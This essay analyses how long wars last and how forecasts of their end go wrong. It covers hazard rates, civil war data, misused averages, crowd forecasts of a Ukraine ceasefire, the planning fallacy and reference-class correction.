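If wars ended at a constant rate, their mean length would be about 1.44 times the median, or 200 days for a median of 139. The actual mean is 408 days, nearly three times the median, because the rate falls as wars go on, leaving a small group that last for years.

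Wars may become harder to end as they go on. Each side has more dead to justify, its leaders have staked more on winning, and it may not trust the other side to keep a deal. CSIS relied on this assumption in March 2022 when it warned that the chance of ending the war in Ukraine would shrink after the first thirty days.

But the rate can fall without any war becoming harder to end. Suppose 2,000 wars begin on the same day. Half are quick wars, with a constant 50% chance of ending in any month, and half are slow wars, with a constant 5% chance.

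| Month | Quick wars at the start | Slow wars at the start | Wars that end in the month | Chance of ending, all wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 550 | 27.5% |
| 2 | 500 | 950 | 298 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 250 | 903 | 170 | 14.8% |
| 4 | 125 | 857 | 105 | 10.7% |

The average chance that an ongoing war will end within the month falls from 27.5% in the first month to about 11% in the fourth. This happens because most of the quick wars have finished, although no individual war has become less likely to end. Quick wars are half of the total at the start, but only about an eighth of those still going by the fourth month. The rate keeps falling towards 5% as the surviving wars come to be almost all slow ones.

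In this example, the conditional median is just under three months at the start of a war and about sixteen months once the war has lasted four months. A forecaster who knew the whole table but could not tell a quick war from a slow one should use these medians as forecasts. If the war turned out to be slow, the first forecast would seem naive in hindsight, though no better one was possible on the day.

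Civil wars seem to behave like this. When Fearon analysed all 128 together, an ending became slightly less likely with each passing year. After he allowed for five features, the trend reversed, and among civil wars of the same type an ending became somewhat more likely each year. The features were whether the war began with a coup or revolution, whether it was in Eastern Europe or the former Soviet Union, whether the rebels' territory was cut off from the capital by sea or a border, whether it was a "sons of the soil" war, and whether the rebels lived off contraband such as diamonds or cocaine. He estimated the shape parameter of his curve, which equals 1 when the hazard rate is constant and exceeds 1 when it rises, at 1.21, with a standard error of 0.09.

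Fearon found those five features by sorting the wars by length and looking for patterns, and he acknowledged that he should have set aside a third or a half of the cases to test them on. Features chosen this way will look better at separating quick wars from slow ones than they are, so the rise in the hazard rate may be partly an artefact. The result shows that a falling hazard rate in pooled data is weak evidence that wars harden with time, but it covers only civil wars and does not rule out hardening in wars between states.

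Wars may become harder to end as they continue, or the falling rate at which they end may come only from the mixture of easy-to-end and hard-to-end wars. A forecaster who knows only how long a war has lasted gets the same odds from the pooled curve either way, but the difference matters a great deal to a diplomat. If wars do become harder to end, delaying talks by a month makes peace less likely. If the falling rate comes only from the mixture, a war that is unlikely to end in its sixth month was just as unlikely to end in its first, and the reason to hurry is to save the lives that would be lost each month.

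### The "decade" and the "two months"

People often drop the qualifications when they repeat a base rate. CSIS gave an average of over a decade for wars that outlast their first year, but added the words "resulting in sporadic clashes". Two years later the Stimson Center's *Ending the War in Ukraine* (2024) applied the figure to Ukraine, saying that unless the fighting ends in the first year, "conventional wars last over a decade on average". It left out the words about sporadic clashes and used "conventional wars" for a set of conflicts that includes some with a few dozen deaths a year.

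The war in Ukraine is far more intense than a series of sporadic clashes. Uppsala recorded 94,700 deaths in it in 2025 alone, nearly four thousand times the 25 a year that keep a conflict in its data. The Correlates of War list is a closer comparison for Ukraine, and only one of its 95 wars between states lasted ten years. The wars on it that continued past their first year must therefore have averaged well under a decade.

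Even in the Uppsala data, the length of a war depends on how pauses are counted. A war that stops and starts again can count as two short wars or as one long war with a gap. Abroad Review's *How do wars end*, a 2026 review of research on peace settlements, counts 52 wars between states from 1946 to 2023 and 72 endings, 18 of which did not last ten years. The border conflict between Ethiopia and Eritrea returned to the data in 2016, after one large battle, and left it the following year, when Uppsala recorded no deaths. CSIS's *Peace, Ceasefire, or Stalemate?*, a later analysis of the same source, observes that conflicts often decline to lower levels of violence instead of ending. A mean length of more than a decade fairly describes how long some pairs of governments continue fighting that kills a few soldiers on each side.

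Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, wrote in Russia Matters' *Why an Unjust Peace Is Better Than More War in Ukraine* (2026) that the average war between states lasts less than two years, but that major Russian and American wars since 1945 have lasted more than a decade on average. The second average depends on which wars count as major, and a long war is more likely to seem major afterwards. The Gulf War of 1991 involved more than half a million American troops but lasted only six weeks. On the day Allison's article appeared, the war in Ukraine had lasted 1,461 days, longer than roughly nine in ten of the wars on Ellis's list.

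The opposite error makes wars look too short. Chris Blattman, an economist and political scientist at the University of Chicago, has given at least three figures for the length of the average war. His essay *The Hard Truth About Long Wars*, from late 2022, put it at three to four months over the last two centuries. In February 2023 he said "maybe 100 days" in *An Interview with Chris Blattman on Ukraine and Why We Fight* (Frick, 2023). In the summer of 2026 he told the NPR reporters Wong and Woods, in *If wars are so costly, why do we keep fighting them?*, that he thought it was less than two months, and that the war in Iran fitted the pattern. A public radio station posted that interview on 1 July, 123 days after the Iran war began. His remark about Iran makes sense only if he counted the war as ending with the April ceasefire.

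Blattman's average of two months cannot be the mean for the wars on the Correlates of War list. Vietnam, the First World War and Korea together lasted about 6,400 days. Even if the other 92 wars on the list had lasted no time at all, the mean would be 68 days. Blattman was probably thinking of a median, or of a longer list that includes brief border clashes. The post-1945 median of under three months is close to his figure, and his main point, that most wars are short, is correct. But a listener who takes "average" to mean the mean will underestimate the typical cost of war several times over.

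Blattman had also expected the war in Ukraine, if it came at all, to be quick. A year after the invasion he told Frick that he stood by this as "almost always your best prediction", though it had turned out wrong. That is a reasonable defence of a forecast made at the start of a war. He also said that another year of fighting was quite likely, which fits the survival curve for wars that have already outlasted the typical length.

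### Why wars in progress are mostly long ones

The wars under way on any given day give a misleading picture of how long wars last. Long wars are overrepresented among them because they continue for years, while short wars end quickly.

The five invented wars from earlier lasted 20, 50, 100, 250 and 1,580 days, so they would fill 2,000 days if they followed one another without a gap. A day picked at random from that period would have a 79% chance of falling in the longest war. The war under way on that day would last about 1,286 days on average, although the mean length of the five wars is 400 days and the median is 100.

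Fearon's figures for civil wars were misread in the same way. He reported that the average age of the wars in progress had risen steadily since 1945 and reached almost 16 years in 1999. An article quoted in Greenspun's *Civil wars last longer these days* (2015) treated this as the average length of all civil wars, claiming that many in 1945 were over after about two years and that by 1999 they lasted about sixteen years on average. Fearon estimated a mean duration of 11.1 years and a median of 7.1 for all the wars in his data, finished and unfinished.

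The rise over time is also partly due to the list starting in 1945, which meant that no war on it could be more than five years old in 1950. Civil wars then broke out at about 2.3 a year and ended at about 1.85 a year, so the number of unfinished wars grew, and long wars accumulated as short ones ended. The average age of unfinished wars would have risen even if new wars had lasted just as long as old ones.

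The effect also distorts how people judge forecasts. The forecaster who said 139 days for every war between states guessed too low for only half of the wars. But the average war on the list lasted 408 days, and at least 269 of those days, about two thirds, came after the predicted end. A journalist who picked a day of fighting at random would therefore find, about two times out of three or more, that the war had already outlasted its forecast.

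## Outside forecasts: statistical models, experts and crowds

A leader who starts a war has reasons to hope it will be short and to say so. Professors, military analysts and hobby forecasters mostly lack those reasons, so their predictions help separate the effect of leaders' motives from the difficulty of forecasting. If these outsiders also expect wars to end too soon, motives cannot be the whole explanation. The evidence comes mainly from the wars in Iraq and Ukraine, and outsiders' forecasts were better for Iraq.

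### A statistical model of war length

The best-known model of how long wars last is in Bennett and Stam's *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985* (1996). It uses data on past wars to estimate how much each feature of a war raises or lowers its hazard rate. The main features are the terrain and the two sides' strategies, military capabilities and types of government. To forecast a new war, an analyst enters its features and gets a survival curve for wars of that kind.

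In Bennett and Stam's model, the length of a war depends heavily on strategy. An army using manoeuvre tries to disrupt its enemy with fast thrusts, one using attrition tries to destroy the enemy's forces, and one using punishment tries to make the war too painful to continue. Guerrilla war is a form of punishment and tends to last. Rough terrain and evenly matched armies also make wars longer. These military factors matter more than whether the governments are democratic. Surprise attacks, which some planners count on to win quickly, have little effect on average.

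They also found no sign that a war's age changes its chance of ending once the model accounts for the other features. Fearon likewise found no decline over time in the chance of ending among civil wars of the same type, so the decline in the raw data probably comes mostly from mixing quick wars with slow ones. The evidence is weaker for wars between states, because there are fewer of them and a modest decline could go undetected.

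Bennett and Stam published a forecast for Iraq on 1 April 2003, twelve days after the invasion began and about a week before Baghdad fell. They could not have adjusted it to fit the result, so it is a better test than any comparison with past wars. But the forecast depended on the strategies an analyst entered, because the model implies a short war if the Iraqi army fights in the open and a far longer one if Iraqis rely on ambushes and roadside bombs. When Bennett and Stam scored the forecast in *Foreign Policy Analysis* in 2006, the war between the two armies had been over for three years, but the insurgency was still going on. As with Rumsfeld's five months, the forecast's accuracy depends on which of those wars it covered. In early April 2003 the insurgency had barely begun, so an analyst would have had to guess the Iraqi strategy, the input that mattered most.

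Bennett and Stam later found mistakes in their own account of the model's accuracy. *Revisiting Predictions of War Duration* (2009) corrected the figures and proposed a new measure, the proportional reduction in error, which compares the model with a naive forecast that ignores the features of each war. To take invented numbers, if the naive forecast misses by 300 days on average and the model by 210, the model has reduced the error by 30%. By this measure the model did significantly better than the naive forecast. But this result only shows how closely the model matches the wars it was built from, and a model nearly always does worse on new wars.

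### Twenty-eight insurgencies

Another outside forecast for Iraq compared it with similar wars. In 2004 the US Army's Center for Army Analysis hired the Dupuy Institute, a small American organisation that studies the history of combat, to estimate how many Americans would die in the insurgency. According to its *Forecasting the Iraqi Insurgency* (2016), the institute picked 28 insurgencies since the Second World War in which a developed country had sent troops to a developing one to support or set up a local government. Each had lasted more than a year, as Iraq's already had. The institute compared the cases on ten factors, including the country's size, the length of its borders and the number of insurgents, and Iraq fell into the worst category on nine of them.

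In January 2005 the institute told the army that the insurgency would last "around 10 or so years" and might kill 5,000 to 10,000 Americans. Vice-President Cheney, by contrast, said in May 2005 that the insurgency was in its "last throes". American troops left in December 2011, 105 months after the invasion, by which time 4,485 of them had died. The institute's forecast was too high for American deaths and slightly too long for the time until the American withdrawal, but too short for the insurgency, since the fighting was still going on in 2016.

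Leaving out insurgencies that ended within a year was sensible, because Iraq's had already lasted 21 months. But this is one forecast, which the institute chose to describe eleven years later, and an organisation that sells forecasts has more reason to write about successes than failures.

### Kyiv in 2022

Outsiders did much worse at the start of the war in Ukraine. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers post probabilities and build up a track record, the forecast probability that Kyiv would fall by 1 April 2022 reached 90% on the first day of the invasion. On 28 February it was 69%, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, and 54% on Manifold, a similar site where users bet with play money. Metaculus users gave a 71% chance that Russia would take at least three of six big cities by 1 June. Russia took two, Kherson and Mariupol.

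A war can go on after the capital falls, as it did in Iraq after the fall of Baghdad. Still, these forecasters, most of whom had no stake in the outcome, expected Ukraine's main defence to collapse within weeks, much as the Russian planners and General Milley did. Their error suggests that Ukraine's resistance was hard to foresee from outside, and that Russia's planners could have expected a quick win without being unusually deluded.

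Some well-known commentators made the same mistake. Anatoly Karlin, a Russian nationalist writer, correctly predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine but expected Ukrainian resistance to collapse within a week. Richard Hanania, an American commentator, also predicted the invasion, and thought the war might go like the fall of Kabul in 2021. He had argued that a country with so few children would not fight a long insurgency. He later wrote that this "may well have been motivated reasoning", which suggests that motives can bias outsiders' forecasts too. The strategist Edward Luttwak correctly argued that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine easily, but wrongly concluded that Putin would not invade.

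The Metaculus forecast for Kyiv then fell almost every day, from 14% on 14 March (Astral Codex Ten, *Mantic Monday 3/14/22*, 2022) to 2% a week later (Astral Codex Ten, *Mantic Monday 3/21/22*, 2022). Alexander wondered whether forecasters were changing their minds too slowly, since anyone who noticed a steady decline could have predicted the next day's drop. A reader pointed out that a forecast with a deadline should drift down anyway. The chance that a radioactive atom decays by 1 April shrinks every day that it does not decay, even though nobody has learned anything new about the atom.

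If the risk to Kyiv was the same every day, a 69% chance over the 32 days from 28 February is about 3.6% a day. At that rate, the forecast should have been 48% on 14 March, with 18 days left, and 33% on 21 March, with 11 days left. Passing time therefore explains about half of the fall from 69% to 2%. The other half came from what forecasters learned about the two armies. They may have learned it too slowly, but they had abandoned their first view within a month.

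### Three crowds and one ceasefire

In March 2025, after President Trump had begun pressing Russia and Ukraine to negotiate, three forecasting platforms all asked their users when a ceasefire or peace agreement between the two countries would first take effect. The platforms were Metaculus, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since closed, and Glimt, a mostly Swedish site run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Users could choose a quarter of 2025 or "not before 2026". The rules required a ceasefire that both governments declared and that covered all the fighting, not just one region.

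| Platform | Forecasters | "Not before 2026", 31 March | "Not before 2026", 8 May | Squared error, 31 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | 77 | 61% | 72% | 0.15 |
| Glimt | 1,608 | 56% | 60% | 0.19 |
| Metaculus | 47 | 26% | 47% | 0.55 |

Russia and Ukraine reached no ceasefire in 2025. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *When will a bilateral ceasefire or peace agreement in the Russo-Ukraine conflict* (2025) reports that its crowd, by then 121 people, gave "not before 2026" a 98% probability when the question closed.

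The last column of the table shows each crowd's error at the end of March. The error is the squared difference between the crowd's probability and the outcome, where an event that happened counts as 1. For the RAND crowd that is (1 − 0.61)², or 0.15. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Two of the crowds did better than a 50% forecast would have, and Metaculus did much worse.

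Two of the three platforms in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's May summary considered a ceasefire before 2026 unlikely. RAND wrote the same of the third, Metaculus, but Metaculus users thought a ceasefire in 2025 slightly more likely than not. Although "not before 2026" was their most popular single answer, the three remaining quarters of 2025 added up to 53%.

The small Metaculus group may have been an odd sample, but a larger one was also more hopeful than the other two platforms. Early in 2025, the 1,220 forecasters on a separate Metaculus question, *Will there be a bilateral ceasefire in the Russo-Ukraine conflict before 2026?* (2024), put the chance at 59%, lower than the group of 47 had. In RAND's crowd, 27% had a strong record, compared with 8% on Metaculus, and Glimt's users had long focused on Ukraine. Either difference could explain the gap, but one question isn't enough evidence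 to separate their effects.

Peter Ellis's survival curve for wars between states can be used to check all three. On 31 March 2025 the war in Ukraine was 1,131 days old. About 13% of the wars on his list lasted that long, and half of those were still going about 600 days later. If the chance of an ending was steady over that stretch, the war had roughly a 27% chance of ending in the last nine months of 2025. A forecaster who used only the war's age would have beaten every crowd, with a squared error of 0.07. The comparison is rough, since only about a dozen wars on the list lasted that long, and a ceasefire can take effect without ending a war. Also, when an event doesn't happen, the forecast that gave it the lowest probability gets the best score, whether or not that forecast was well founded.

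The platforms also asked how long a ceasefire would last if one began in 2025. At the end of March, Glimt's users gave a 69% chance that it would last less than thirty days, RAND's 51% and Metaculus's 27%. Nobody can score those forecasts because there was no ceasefire.

### The date keeps moving

Later forecasts for the war followed the same pattern, though less strongly. In July 2025 the median answer to Metaculus' *When will there be a bilateral ceasefire or peace agreement* (2023) was 9 February 2026, with a one-in-four chance of neither before 13 December 2026. In January 2026 users of Good Judgment Open, a site that grew out of an American government forecasting tournament, gave a 31% chance of an agreement by the end of September in response to *When will Russia and Ukraine sign or announce an agreement* (2025). Neither a ceasefire nor a peace agreement had come by 9 February or by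 the end of September.

By the summer of 2026 the expected date had moved to late 2027. *Коли закінчиться війна?* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, gave the forecasters' ceasefire date as 24 November 2027. In early August Komersant Ukrainian's *The war will not end within the next three years* reported a Metaculus median of December 2027, a 15% chance of an end by the close of 2026, and a pessimistic estimate of May 2029. The headline contradicts that median, which implies an even chance that the war ends within about sixteen months.

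If a war has a constant chance of ending each month, the median forecast of its end date moves one day later for each day the war continues, so a median that keeps moving later is not by itself a sign of bias. In the 13 months between July 2025 and August 2026, the Metaculus median moved about 22 months later. Assuming that Komersant was describing the same question, the extra nine months or so suggest that forecasters had started out too hopeful and were correcting for it.

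The newest forecasts come from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money. On 23 October 2026, its prices implied an 81.5% chance of peace talks on Ukraine by the end of the year but only a 13.5% chance of a ceasefire (Lopez 2026, *Ukraine Peace Talk Odds Pass 80%*). The implied chance of a ceasefire by the end of 2027 fell nine points in a day, to about 44% (Mann 2026, *Ukraine Ceasefire Odds Fall to 44%*).

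The talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November produced one concrete result, an agreement to exchange prisoners (Euronews, *Abu Dhabi peace talks end with prisoner exchange agreement*, 2026). Territory remained the main obstacle, and the American negotiators thought the two sides did not trust each other at all, according to Meduza's *Russia–Ukraine peace talks conclude in Abu Dhabi with prisoner exchange agreement* (2026). Even so, Ukraine suggested that a deal was possible "by the New Year". Bettors on Polymarket had put the chance of a ceasefire by then at about one in seven. Ukraine's leaders may not have believed their own date, since a government in negotiations may name an early one to keep its allies interested or to put pressure on its opponent.

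### Testing forecasters on more than one war

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often things happen. Although thousands of people answered the Ukraine questions, we can learn little about calibration from them, because one surprise, such as Russia's refusal to accept a ceasefire in 2025, can make nearly all the forecasts wrong together. It takes roughly 84 unrelated cases to distinguish a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time, which is almost as many as the wars on Ellis's list.

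Larger tests exist for political forecasting in general, but few isolate timing. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes one that does. The psychologist Barbara Mellers asked some forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria was to fall within three months, and asked others the same question for six months. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. If the risk is steady, a 40% chance over three months becomes 64% over six, so the two answers cannot both be sensible. The forecasters with the best records, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, gave 15% and 24%, close to what a steady risk implies. Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

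People who ignore the deadline in this way judge whether an event will happen at all, then give that answer for whatever date the question contains. They will tend to overestimate the chance that it happens by a near date and underestimate the chance that it happens by a distant one. If they believe that a war will probably end, for example, they will overestimate the chance that it ends by Christmas. People can make this mistake without having a stake in the war, so it could affect generals and hobbyists alike.

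Experts do not clearly forecast better than amateurs. A review by the consultancy Arb, which Astral Codex Ten summarised in March 2022, found good evidence that skilled forecasters beat the general public, but few sound comparisons with specialists. In a study of American intelligence analysts, the average volunteer did worse than the analysts, and volunteers did better only when researchers combined their forecasts using a sophisticated weighting method.

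*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), by the Dartmouth College political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, reports the largest test of officials. Friedman collected more than 60,000 judgements from about 1,900 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the probability that statements about the present and the future were true. Statements they rated 90% likely to be true were true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly.

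If officials are as overconfident about how long wars last as they were in Friedman's tests, those who are 90% sure that a war will be over by Christmas will be wrong four times in ten instead of one time in ten. However, Friedman did not test forecasts of war lengths, and overconfidence does not necessarily make forecasts too short. If officials give too narrow a range around the median, about as many wars will end before it as after it.

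*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* also reports that the officials were especially prone to judging false statements to be true. For war lengths, the effect of that habit would depend on how the question is worded. Officials who lean towards "yes" would expect a war to end too early if asked whether it will end by June, but to last too long if asked whether it will still be going on in June. Planners and journalists nearly always ask when a war will end. No published study seems to have asked officials both versions of the question.

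## The planning fallacy

The volunteers who forecast the war in Ukraine were predicting what other people would do. A government that goes to war is also predicting how its own plan will go, and people tend to be too optimistic about their own plans, even for tasks as ordinary as writing an essay.

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977, published in a journal in 1979), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky gave the name "planning fallacy" to the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. They observed it in scientists and writers, despite their long experience of missing their own schedules, and in engineers estimating the time needed to repair power stations. Wishful thinking accounts for some of this, but the error often occurs even when guessing too low carries a penalty.

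People who commit the planning fallacy expect a task to finish on time even though they know that similar tasks have usually run late, as Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) point out in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. A student may correctly believe that she nearly always finishes essays later than she meant to, and still believe, probably wrongly, that she will finish this one by Thursday. Someone who thinks that essays usually get done on time is misinformed, which is a different error.

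### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky attributed the error to the kind of information people use. A forecaster can look at the parts of the particular project or at how long similar projects took. They called these the internal and external approaches. *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) called the internal approach the "inside view", and the external approach is now usually called the "outside view".

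The inside view tends to produce short forecasts because a plan can go wrong in many ways, each unlikely. Suppose ten things could delay a building, such as a strike or a late delivery, and each independently has a 5% chance of happening. The chance that none happens is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A planner who considers each delay in turn can reasonably dismiss every one and still face about a 40% chance of finishing late. Kahneman and Tversky added that planners who allow extra time rarely allow enough, because they start from the original date and stay close to it.

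### Five studies of students

Buehler and colleagues ran five studies at the University of Waterloo in Canada. In the first, they telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked each for a best estimate of when they would submit it, a date if everything went as well as possible, and a date if everything went as badly as possible. On average the students expected to need 33.9 days and took 55.5. Those averages exclude four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Only 29.7% submitted by their best estimate, and 48.7% by their worst-case date.

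Skew alone cannot explain that result. Thesis times have a long tail, as wars do, so the average could exceed an unbiased forecast of the median. But if the students' forecasts had been unbiased, about half of them would have finished by their predicted dates, and fewer than a third did. Their worst-case dates were about as late as their best estimates should have been.

In the next study, 104 students each predicted when they would finish two tasks that they meant to complete within a week, one for university and one not, such as fixing a bicycle. They expected the university work to take 5.8 days, but it took 10.7. They expected the other tasks to take 5.0 days, but those took 9.2. On average, the students were 74% sure they would finish their university work by the date they predicted, but only 37% did. The researchers told only some of the students that they would check the forecasts.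 Both groups were equally optimistic, so the students were probably not just trying to look efficient.

Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to speak their thoughts aloud as they predicted when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of the thoughts were plans for doing the work, while only 3% were about problems that might arise and 1% about past problems. The students could remember past failures when asked, but they blamed their own on causes that were more temporary and specific than those they gave for a friend's. A student who blames a late essay on a broken computer sees no reason to expect the next one to be late.

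The fourth study tried to correct the forecasts. Each of 123 students had to complete an hour of computer exercises within one or two weeks. One group only forecast when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. A third group also worked out the date they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that might happen. The computer recorded when each student finished. In the last study, 123 other students forecast when members of the first group would finish.

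| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Actual | Average size of error | Share finished by the forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with no prompt | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Students who recalled past work | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Students who connected past work to this task | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 1.9 days | 60% |
| Observers forecasting for the students with no prompt | 8.5 days | 6.8 days | 2.7 days | 68% |

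Recalling the past made little difference, but connecting it to the present task removed the bias. The average size of the error hardly changed, however, because the forecasts were now too long about as often as they were too short. Removing the bias would help a government if an overrun does more harm than an early finish, but it would not help anyone who needs to know when a particular war will end.

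The observers overestimated how long the students would take, whereas the students underestimated it. Almost half of the observers mentioned the student's past record, compared with 2% of the students themselves. The students said they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but they finished these exercises well ahead of that, so a prediction based on the record alone would have been much too pessimistic.

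### What later research has added

Other researchers have repeatedly found that people underestimate how long their tasks will take. *Backward planning*, a 2016 paper by Wiese and colleagues, lists experiments by several groups that found this error in personal, academic and work-related tasks. Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei (2026), in *Time's Influence*, reviewed 25 empirical studies of the planning fallacy for the *Annual Review of Psychology*. They treat the error as established but do not combine the studies into one estimate of its size. They also want more research done in the field, and they name politics as one area it should move into.

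Researchers agree less about the remedies. Lawrence Sanna and Norbert Schwarz reported in 2004 that students made more realistic forecasts after listing reasons they might do badly in an exam. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues repeated the experiment and did not find the effect, as they reported in a 2018 conference poster, *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*. Their result casts doubt on this remedy but not on the planning fallacy itself.

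One of the remedies that Gülüm Taş and colleagues found most often is to break a task into parts and estimate each one. This seems to conflict with Kahneman and Tversky, who blamed the error on attention to the parts. Both could be right, because listing the parts can remind people of work they had forgotten, such as compiling a bibliography, but does not show them how likely something is to go wrong. In some of the studies reviewed, the explanation is instead that people misremember how long past tasks took. If so, the outside view will also fail unless it uses written records.

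### Do war plans fail in the same way?

The planning fallacy would lead leaders to sincerely predict that a war will end sooner than it does if three things are true. First, leaders and their staffs forecast a war by working through their campaign plan. Second, the plan finishes on time only if nearly every step succeeds. Third, the planners know that similar wars ran long but blame those overruns on circumstances they think do not apply to their own war.

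There is good evidence that military planners take the inside view. The German plan to defeat France in six weeks and the Russian plan to overrun Ukraine in ten days were both timetables. But if the inside view were the main problem, outsiders without a plan should have expected a longer fight, just as observers in the University of Waterloo study expected students to take longer than the students predicted. General Milley and the volunteer forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a longer fight in Ukraine, so a shared misjudgement of the two armies explains those forecasts better than the planning fallacy does. The theory fits the occupation of Iraq better, because the Dupuy Institute, an outsider, expected a much longer insurgency than the American government did.

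The premise that nearly every step must succeed applies, if anything, more to war than to building, because an enemy looks for the step whose failure will do the most damage, while a builder's delays come mostly from chance. One failure can also cause others, as when a blocked road leaves a whole column without fuel. Wars also lack the deadlines that limited the students' delays. Among students with a deadline for their university work, 81% met it, even though most missed their own forecast. The thesis students, who had no external deadline, overran their forecasts by three weeks on average.

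The planning fallacy can help explain why a war outlasts its plan, but not why so many wars are short. A war can end early because the enemy gives up, which has no equivalent in construction or essay writing. The Prussians in 1866 and the Israelis in 1967 won faster than many outsiders expected because their opponents' armies collapsed.

The weakest premise in applying the planning fallacy to wars is that leaders know similar wars ran long. Schlieffen wrote in 1909 that long wars had become impossible. He was too optimistic about wars in general, so his mistake was not the planning fallacy. A leader who thinks most wars between states end within months would not be badly wrong either. To identify the planning fallacy, a historian would need evidence of what the same person believed about wars in general and about the war at hand. Donald Trump came close to providing it in April 2026, when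 he mentioned the length of past wars yet still expected a quick deal with Iran. But he may have mentioned the long wars to make his own look short, not as evidence of how long it would last.

Unlike the students, who had to finish a whole thesis, leaders choose their goals and can change them. A president can end a war early by settling for less, or extend it by asking for more, as Truman's government did in Korea when it moved from defending the South to trying to unite the country. When the goals expand, the original forecast may have been reasonable for the war the government first planned.

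The evidence for the planning fallacy comes largely from students doing small tasks, and may not apply to general staffs with years of training. Kahneman and Tversky replied that experts and laypeople share many errors of judgement, and cited power station engineers. Large public projects are closer to wars in scale. In 1957, planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in early 1963 and cost $7 million. A reduced version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. But as Buehler and colleagues point out, promoters may deliberately understate the time and cost to win approval, so an overrun does not show that anyone believed the original date.

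### Rapport's account of Iraq

In *The Long and Short of It* (2012), the political scientist Aaron Rapport proposed a different explanation for the optimism before the invasion of Iraq. He noted that George W. Bush and Donald Rumsfeld were optimistic about what would follow the fall of Saddam Hussein, but not when they discussed the plans for combat. Rapport considered several other explanations, including friction between civilian and military officials and the drawbacks of diverting effort from the invasion, but argued that none of them fully explains why the same people were careful about one stage and hopeful about the other.

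Rapport's answer relies on construal-level theory, which holds that people think about near events in concrete terms and distant events in abstract ones. They consider how feasible an action is when it is about to happen, but when it comes at the end of a long sequence, they think more about how desirable the goal is and so underestimate the costs and risks. In late 2002, officials worked through troop numbers and supply routes for the invasion, which was the near stage, but when they thought about the occupation that would follow, they focused on the goal of a free Iraq.

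The planning fallacy would make planners too optimistic about every stage of their plan, including the invasion. Rapport's account predicts this optimism only about the later stages, which fits the Iraq War better. Rumsfeld allowed up to five months for fighting that took six weeks, while the occupation lasted years longer than his government expected.

One document suggests that Rumsfeld did think concretely about what would follow the invasion of Iraq. On 15 October 2002, five months before it began, he sent Bush a secret list of 29 things that could go wrong. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Rumsfeld's "Parade of Horribles"* (2011) reprints it. One item was that the effort after Saddam's fall might take eight to ten years instead of two to four. American troops stayed for almost nine. Douglas Feith, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Rumsfeld and had his own reputation to defend,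 wrote in *War and Decision* (2008) that the list was more hard-hitting than any warning he saw from the State Department or the CIA, though he conceded that it did not include the kind of organised insurgency that followed. Rumsfeld may not have thought the longer effort likely, since the wording of the item suggests that two to four years was the working assumption.

Ukraine is harder to explain with Rapport's argument, which implies that planners think most carefully about the feasibility of the nearest stage. The Russian plan failed in its first ten days.

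The theory behind his account has also done badly in recent tests. *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which many laboratories repeated four kinds of experiment. One came from the 1998 paper that introduced the idea about feasibility and desirability, and it tests whether people who imagine doing something in the distant future describe it more abstractly, for instance as "securing the house" instead of "putting a key in the lock". The effect was 0.92 standard deviations in the original, which is large, but only 0.08 in the repeat. A separate project, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), repeated 20 randomly selected studies with samples two and a half times the original size, and 19 failed to replicate.

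The experiment with the large original effect measured abstract thinking, not how much weight people give to desirability, so its failure to replicate is indirect evidence against Rapport's view. Some experiments on war and peace do support him. Stanford's business school describes one in which Nir Halevy and Yair Berson asked people about the prospects for peace in eastern Ukraine by either 2020 or 2030. Those asked about 2030 were significantly more hopeful. This could be good reasoning, since peace is more likely to come within a longer period. Halevy and Berson ran four more experiments to rule out such explanations.

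Rapport may have described the pattern in Iraq correctly even if construal-level theory does not explain it. The American army had fought the Iraqi army in 1991 and knew how to plan against it. The Pentagon knew much less about whether millions of Iraqis would accept a new government, which the outcome after the invasion depended on. Officials could have been careful about the invasion and hopeful about its aftermath because they understood the invasion better, regardless of how far in the future either was.

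### Reference-class forecasting

The standard correction for the planning fallacy is reference-class forecasting, which starts from how long similar cases took. Kahneman and Tversky set out a version in five steps. The forecaster picks a class of comparable cases, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and makes an intuitive estimate for the present case. The forecaster then judges how well such estimates usually predict outcomes, and moves the estimate towards the class average, moving it further if they predict poorly.

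The correction is

corrected forecast = A + c × (I − A),

where A is the class average, I is the intuitive estimate and c measures predictability, from 0 for no predictive power to 1 for perfect prediction. One way to estimate c is to ask how often the forecaster could tell which of two cases will have the higher outcome. If the answer is a proportion p, then c is roughly 2p − 1, so someone who is right half the time, which is no better than a coin toss, gets a c of 0.

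Suppose a leader expects a war to last 35 days and can pick the longer of two wars 65% of the time, which makes c 0.3. The average war between states on Ellis's list lasted 408 days, so the corrected forecast is 408 + 0.3 × (35 − 408), or about 296 days. A leader who wants a typical length instead of an average could start from the median of 139 days, which gives about 108 days, still roughly three times the original forecast.

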